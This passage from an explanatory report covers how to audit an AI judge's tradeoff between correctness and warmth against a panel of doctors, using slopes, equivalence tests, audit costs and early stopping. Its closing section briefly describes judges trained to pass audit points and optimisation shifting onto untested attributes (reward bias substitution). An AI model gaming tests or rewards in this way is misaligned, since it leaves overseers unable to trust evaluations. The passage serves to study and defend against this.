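Awuni and colleagues had three researchers label 400 pairs of answers, then excluded one researcher, partly because that person agreed poorly with the other two. The remaining two gave the same label to 66.5% of the pairs (kappa 0.48), and the team used only those pairs as its human reference. This is reasonable for checking quality, but a tradeoff audit that did the same might discard the pairs that show where people trade one good against another at different rates.

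Pooling everyone's choices can give a slope that nobody has, and so can averaging their weights. Suppose half the doctors have a slope of 4, the other half have a slope of 1, and all choose without error. The table shows how many of them pick the warmer answer, alongside the results for a panel whose members all have a slope of 2.

| Warmth offered per unit of correctness | Slope 4 | Slope 1 | Both groups pooled | Everyone at slope 2 |
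|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.6 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A symmetric curve fitted to the pooled choices, with the ratio on a logarithmic scale, crosses 50% at a ratio of 2, so the auditor would report a slope of 2 for both panels. But the divided panel's choices give no reason to prefer a judge with that slope. On any pair that offers between one and four units of warmth, either verdict matches the choices of exactly half the doctors, so judges with slopes of 1.5, 2 and 3 would agree with the panel equally often.

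A single fit can also miss differences in how one person makes tradeoffs in two situations. Dubey and colleagues simulated a chooser whose tolerance $M$ was 0.8 in one setting and 2.0 in another. A single fit to all the data gave a value between the two. The chooser's preference differed between the settings in 21.3% of test comparisons.

### Ranges and distributions

An auditor can handle this instability by measuring the judge's slope in both orders and under several equivalent wordings, doing the same for the doctors, and reporting the range for each. If the judge's slope stays between 0.8 and 1.3 and the doctors' between 2.4 and 3.5, the judge clearly undervalues correctness compared with the doctors, even though neither slope is exact. If the judge's slope runs from 0.5 to 4, the auditor has learned mainly that the judge's tradeoff depends on order and wording.

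The range should include only changes that carry no information. It should exclude the business persona in the hotel experiment, which gave the models a reason to care less about price. A developer who always uses one prompt may need only the slope under that prompt, though editing the prompt later could change the slope.

For a divided panel, the auditor can report the distribution of the doctors' slopes. Estimating a slope for every doctor takes many choices. The auditor can use fewer by fixing a few ratios, such as one, two and four units of warmth per unit of correctness, and reporting the share of doctors who would accept each. In the divided panel, half would accept a ratio of two. A judge that accepts it agrees with that half, and the developer has to decide whether it should. This also works for doctors with a veto, who refuse at every ratio.

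## How would an audit of tradeoffs be run, and when is overall agreement enough?

No one appears to have published a standard procedure for auditing a judge's tradeoffs. The procedure described here combines conjoint analysis, controlled rewriting, and statistical tests from drug regulation. No study seems to have run all of its steps on a judge of text.

*Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* comes closest to this kind of audit. In this November 2026 study, 200 people and 21 language models played a manager who assigns projects to a human worker or an AI system. For each project, they saw how much more or less accurate the human would be than the AI and how much the human would enjoy the work. People needed 3.46 points of enjoyment to make up for one point of accuracy, and 13 of the 21 models had a significantly different rate. The prompt gave both goods as numbers,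 but an auditor of text first has to produce and measure differences in correctness and warmth.

### Choosing goods, points and edits

The auditor first needs to find goods that conflict in practice. One way is to collect several of the system's answers to the same prompt, rate them on a list of attributes, and look for pairs that correlate negatively. Five attributes make ten pairs, but the auditor needs only four slopes at each point, because slopes multiply along a chain. If a unit of correctness is worth three units of warmth, and a unit of warmth is worth two of brevity, then a unit of correctness is worth six of brevity.

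The auditor should next pick points to measure near the answers that users will see. For a reward model, these include answers from a policy already trained against it, because Lamparth and colleagues proved that an auditor can't tell from the original audit data how a correction will work after training.

The points should also cover different situations. When the task-allocation team told 600 more people how much was at stake, these people's rate rose from 2.96 points of enjoyment at low stakes to 4.03 at medium stakes and 6.11 at high stakes. The models' rates also rose, most of them by much more. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did, and at high stakes, 19 gave accuracy more weight. So a model could match people at medium stakes but give enjoyment too much weight at low stakes and accuracy too much at high stakes. An auditor of the medical judge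 should include questions about both minor rashes and blood thinners.

At each point, the auditor writes answers at several levels of correctness and warmth. Raters who take no part in the main comparison check that each edit changed the intended quality by about the intended amount and left the other qualities unchanged. Very small edits can mislead, because if a judge deducts a fixed amount for any error, the slope measured from a tiny error will look very steep. *Cash or Comfort?* found a similar pattern, in which every model's decisions showed a sharp discontinuity near zero inconvenience in at least one scenario.

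The doctors and the judge then compare the same pairs in the same format, with the order randomised. Most pairs should be close to the expected point of indifference, where verdicts depend most on the slope. Reward models may also be least reliable there, since *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that they give diverging scores to responses that people rate about equally.

### A worked comparison

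Suppose the auditor fits a logit to the medical judge's choices and gets weights of 0.62 on correctness and 0.60 on warmth, each with a standard error of 0.06. The judge's slope is 0.62/0.60, or 1.03. The doctors' slope at the same point is 3.0, with a standard error of 0.4. Before collecting any data, the auditor decided that the judge's slope should be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the doctors'.

The ratio of the two slopes is 0.34. To find its uncertainty, the auditor takes logarithms, which turn the ratio into a difference. If the errors in the judge's two weights are independent, the standard errors of the log slopes are

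$$\text{judge: } \sqrt{\left(\tfrac{0.06}{0.62}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{0.06}{0.60}\right)^2} = 0.139, \qquad \text{doctors: } \tfrac{0.4}{3.0} = 0.133$$

and together they give the log ratio a standard error of $\sqrt{0.139^2 + 0.133^2} = 0.193$. The 95% interval for the ratio is

$$\exp\left(\ln 0.344 \pm 1.96 \times 0.193\right) = 0.24 \text{ to } 0.50$$

The whole interval is below 0.8, so the judge fails. In its scores, a loss of correctness is offset by about a third of the warmth that the doctors would require. This simple interval is adequate because both of the judge's weights are about ten standard errors from zero. If a weight were near zero, the auditor would need Fieller's method.

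Using logarithms also means the result doesn't depend on which attribute comes first. The judge's slope of warmth in terms of correctness is 2.9 times the doctors', with an interval of 2.0 to 4.2. Because 1.25 is 1/0.8, the tolerance is the same in either order, and the judge fails by the same margin.

The auditor should also check whether a single slope describes the judge near this point, by refitting the statistical model with an interaction term and by estimating separate slopes for edits that add warmth and edits that remove it. In the task-allocation study, people's rate was 3.01 when the worker would dislike the project and 4.05 when the worker would enjoy it. Eighteen of the 21 models also had different rates in the two cases, but six of those had the higher rate when the worker would dislike the project.

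To look for attributes left out of the test, the auditor can collect natural pairs of answers that match on correctness and warmth. A judge that responds only to those two qualities should show almost no preference between the answers in each pair. If it usually picks the longer one, the auditor should add length to the test.

### Failing to find a difference is not a pass

Suppose a second judge has a slope of 2.7 and the audit is just as imprecise. The ratio is 0.90, with a 95% interval of 0.62 to 1.31. The auditor can't conclude that the judge's tradeoff matches the doctors', because the interval includes not only 1 but also values well outside the tolerance, such as 0.65.

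Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) warn against this mistake in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. In one of their examples, two small groups' heart rates don't differ significantly (p = 0.28), but the data also can't rule out a difference of more than three beats per minute. They recommend an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the difference is too large and checks whether the data can reject that assumption.

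The usual version runs two one-sided tests. Here, one tests whether the ratio is 0.8 or less, and the other whether it is 1.25 or more. The judge passes only if the data reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, which happens exactly when the 90% interval lies inside the tolerance. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes the same procedure for checking whether an effect estimated from a language model's responses matches the human one.

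| Judge's slope | Ratio to doctors' slope | Standard error of log ratio | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.25 to 0.47 | Fail |
| 2.7 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.66 to 1.24 | Inconclusive |
| 2.7, larger samples | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.83 to 0.98 | Pass |

The judge in the last row passes even though its slope differs significantly from the doctors', because the difference is small enough to tolerate. With the larger standard error, no judge could pass, because even a measured ratio of exactly 1 would have a 90% interval of 0.73 to 1.37.

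The tolerance of 0.8 to 1.25 comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which applies it to generic drugs. FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) compares how much of the drug reaches the blood from the generic and from the original product, and requires the confidence interval for the ratio to lie between 80.00% and 125.00%. According to FDA's draft guidance *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), this limit generally rests on a clinical judgment about which products to keep off the market. No one has made a comparable judgment about warmth and correctness.

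A developer could instead derive the tolerance from an acceptable loss. On the quarter-circle frontier used earlier, the doctors lose at most 1% of the attainable score if the developer optimises against a judge with any slope between 2.0 and 5.5. These slopes correspond to ratios from 0.67 to 1.83, a much wider range than the FDA's. The range would differ on another frontier.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) tests whether language models can replace human annotators, and it bases its tolerance on how much two groups of people differ. An auditor could likewise split the doctors into two panels and base the tolerance on the difference between their slopes. But small panels differ partly by chance, so a less precise measurement would make the test more lenient.

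### What an audit costs

The table shows an estimate of how many choices the doctors would have to make to measure one slope at one point. The estimate assumes they choose as consistently as the panel in the earlier conjoint example, whose slope was 2.71, and that the auditor has measured the judge's slope almost exactly. The last column also assumes a tolerance of 0.8 to 1.25 and a judge whose slope is identical to the doctors'.

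| Pairs shown | Choices for a 13% standard error | Choices for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| The three kinds from the earlier example | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| Half a unit of correctness against 1.36 units of warmth | 750 | 2,300 |

The second design needs a third as many choices because its pairs are exactly at the doctors' point of indifference. An auditor won't know that point in advance, so the real number will be higher. At one minute per choice, 2,300 choices take 38 hours of doctors' time. Choices by the same doctor may not be independent. If this makes the standard errors 1.8 times as large, as in one experiment that Acharya and colleagues reanalysed, the auditor needs 3.2 times as many choices.

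For comparison, the 200 participants in the task-allocation study made 63 choices each, or 12,600 in total, and the study's interval of 3.11 to 3.87 implies a standard error of about 6%. The team paid $12 an hour for a session of 15 to 20 minutes and had to recruit 344 people to keep 200, mostly because the others failed attention and bot checks. Doctors would cost far more per hour. The team also collected 12,600 choices from each language model, which a developer can do automatically.

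Human slopes are also expensive because the auditor has to recruit more people to learn how their slopes differ. Asking one doctor repeatedly only gives a more precise estimate of that doctor's slope. The auditor can reuse the same human slope for many judges, as long as the population and the type of question stay the same.

### Stopping early

An auditor can save money by checking the results as they arrive and stopping when the answer is clear, but doing this with ordinary p-values produces too many false positives. In simulations with no true effect, *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* checked for significance after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. About 35% of the simulated studies found a significant effect at some point, instead of the intended 5%.

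The paper replaces the p-value with an e-process, a running measure of the evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the e-process ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so a researcher can check it at any time and stop when it does. With many respondents, the e-process for a single quantity is approximately

$$E_G \approx \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + G}}\; \exp\left(\frac{G}{\lambda + G}\cdot\frac{t^2}{2}\right)$$

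Here $G$ is the number of respondents so far, and $t$ is the distance between the estimate and the hypothesised value, measured in standard errors. The researcher sets the constant $\lambda$ before the study to suit the planned sample size.

This method covers weighted sums of coefficients from a linear regression, so it can't test a ratio directly. The auditor has to restate the question. If the judge's slope is almost exactly 1.03, the judge is within tolerance only if the doctors' slope is between 1.03/1.25 and 1.03/0.8, or 0.83 and 1.29. The auditor therefore fits a linear regression to the doctors' choices and tracks

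$$b_c - 1.29\,b_w$$

If the doctors value warmth at all, their slope is above 1.29 when this quantity is positive. The auditor can stop and fail the judge once the evidence against zero reaches 20 and the estimate is positive. With doctors like those in the earlier example, this would typically take about 600 independent choices, even with $\lambda$ set for a study of 6,900. A pass takes longer because the auditor must show both that this quantity is negative and that $b_c - 0.83\,b_w$ is positive.

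In the paper's reanalysis of a survey about asylum seekers, the effect of a person's reason for migrating was clear after about 400 respondents, while the effect of coming from Syria took about 5,800. In simulations of typical conjoint studies, early stopping often reduced the planned sample by more than 25% on average.

The drawback is that if the study runs to its planned sample size, the interval is about 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary one, by the paper's formula. With all 18,021 respondents in the asylum survey, 20 of the 27 effects were distinguishable from zero, compared with 24 using ordinary intervals.

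### What overall agreement does better

An audit of tradeoffs tests only the goods on its list, so it could miss a judge that misreads dosages or marks down correct answers in an unusual format. Measuring overall agreement with human labels on a large enough set of real answers would count these errors even if nobody had thought to look for them. It also doesn't require rewriting answers or a scale for warmth.

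Overall agreement can also support a formal decision about whether a language model can replace a human annotator. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) draws a panel of at least three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much agreement within the panel changes. With a panel of three, the default margin allows disagreement to rise by up to 10%. About 100 items were often enough, and models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset.

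This test is one-sided, because a model that agrees with the panel better than a person does is a good replacement. A slope can be too high or too low, so it needs both an upper and a lower limit. Omar and colleagues also note that a model can pass the agreement test without being aligned with a smaller group of annotators.

Agreement data can even be enough when the judge makes many mistakes, if the developer only wants an average. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct an estimated win rate for the judge's errors. Suppose the judge recognises a share $q_1$ of true wins and a share $q_0$ of true losses. If it reports a win rate of $p$, the corrected rate is

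$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, the correction lowers a reported win rate of 60% to 50%. The developer estimates $q_1$ and $q_0$ from a sample that people have also labelled. On votes from the website Chatbot Arena, the correction brought the average error close to zero for all six models tested, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

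An auditor could also estimate the win rate directly from the human labels, without a judge. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if the true rate is 50% and the judge recognises wins and losses equally well, using the labels to correct the judge gives a more precise estimate only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to be the better choice at any win rate.

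The correction can work even if the judge's slope is wrong, but only if its error rates stay the same, and a wrong slope can make them vary between kinds of pairs. The medical judge in the earlier example agreed with the doctors on 91% of pairs when correctness and warmth rose together, but on only 62% when they strongly conflicted. Suppose a developer estimates the error rates on the first kind of pair and then evaluates a new model on the second. If the model's true win rate is 30% and the judge errs equally often on wins and losses, the judge will report a win rate of 45%, and the correction will lower it only to 44%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or type of prompt could shift a judge's errors, and suggest correcting separately within groups such as short and long answers.

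### Which uses need which test?

| Use of the judge | What to test |
|---|---|
| Estimating a win rate on answers similar to the labelled sample | Agreement, with the correction for errors |
| Labelling items that have one right answer | Agreement, with a replacement test |
| Comparing models with very different styles | Error rates for each style, and slopes if these rates differ |
| Best-of-N selection | Agreement, and slopes among candidate answers to the same prompt |
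| Reward for reinforcement learning | Agreement and slopes before training, then both again on the trained model's answers |
| Blocking dangerous answers | Whether any amount of warmth or detail gets a dangerous answer accepted |

An audit needs to measure slopes when the score is used for best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, because the score then determines which answers users see. Even then, the auditor can start with a simple check of how the attributes correlate among the system's own answers to the same prompt, both before and after training. If correctness and warmth correlate at 0.5, the medical judge already delivers 96% of the possible gain, so measuring the doctors' slope may not be worth the expense.

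### Could a developer train to the test?

A developer who knows the doctors' slope and the test points could train a judge to match that slope at those points. Buchanan and Foster have already fine-tuned a language model to have a chosen slope between risk and return. Such training is desirable if the improvement extends to other answers, but a match at the test points doesn't guarantee that. It is mathematically possible to change any smooth score in a tiny region around each test point so that the slope there is exactly 3. The scores would hardly change, so nearly every verdict would stay the same.

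A real judge would more likely learn patterns in the auditor's edits. If the rewriter always adds warmth with a sympathetic opening sentence, the judge could learn to weight such sentences correctly and still overvalue reassurance elsewhere in the answer. Training could also shift optimization pressure to an attribute the test doesn't cover, as in reward bias substitution.

The auditor can make this harder by publishing the procedure but keeping the answers secret, and by using new questions and a different rewriter for each audit. New points normally require new human choices, which are expensive to collect. The auditor can do this more cheaply by measuring the doctors' slope at many points once, fitting a curve to predict the slope between those points, and drawing each audit's points from the range the curve covers.

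Repeated audits are a problem even when the answers are secret. A judge whose slope is at the edge of the tolerance has up to a 5% chance of passing one audit, but up to a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent audits. A developer could make small changes to a judge's prompt, rerun the audit each time and report only the pass. To prevent this kind of selective reporting, the FDA requires companies to submit every bioequivalence study they have run on the same formulation of a generic drug, including the failed ones.
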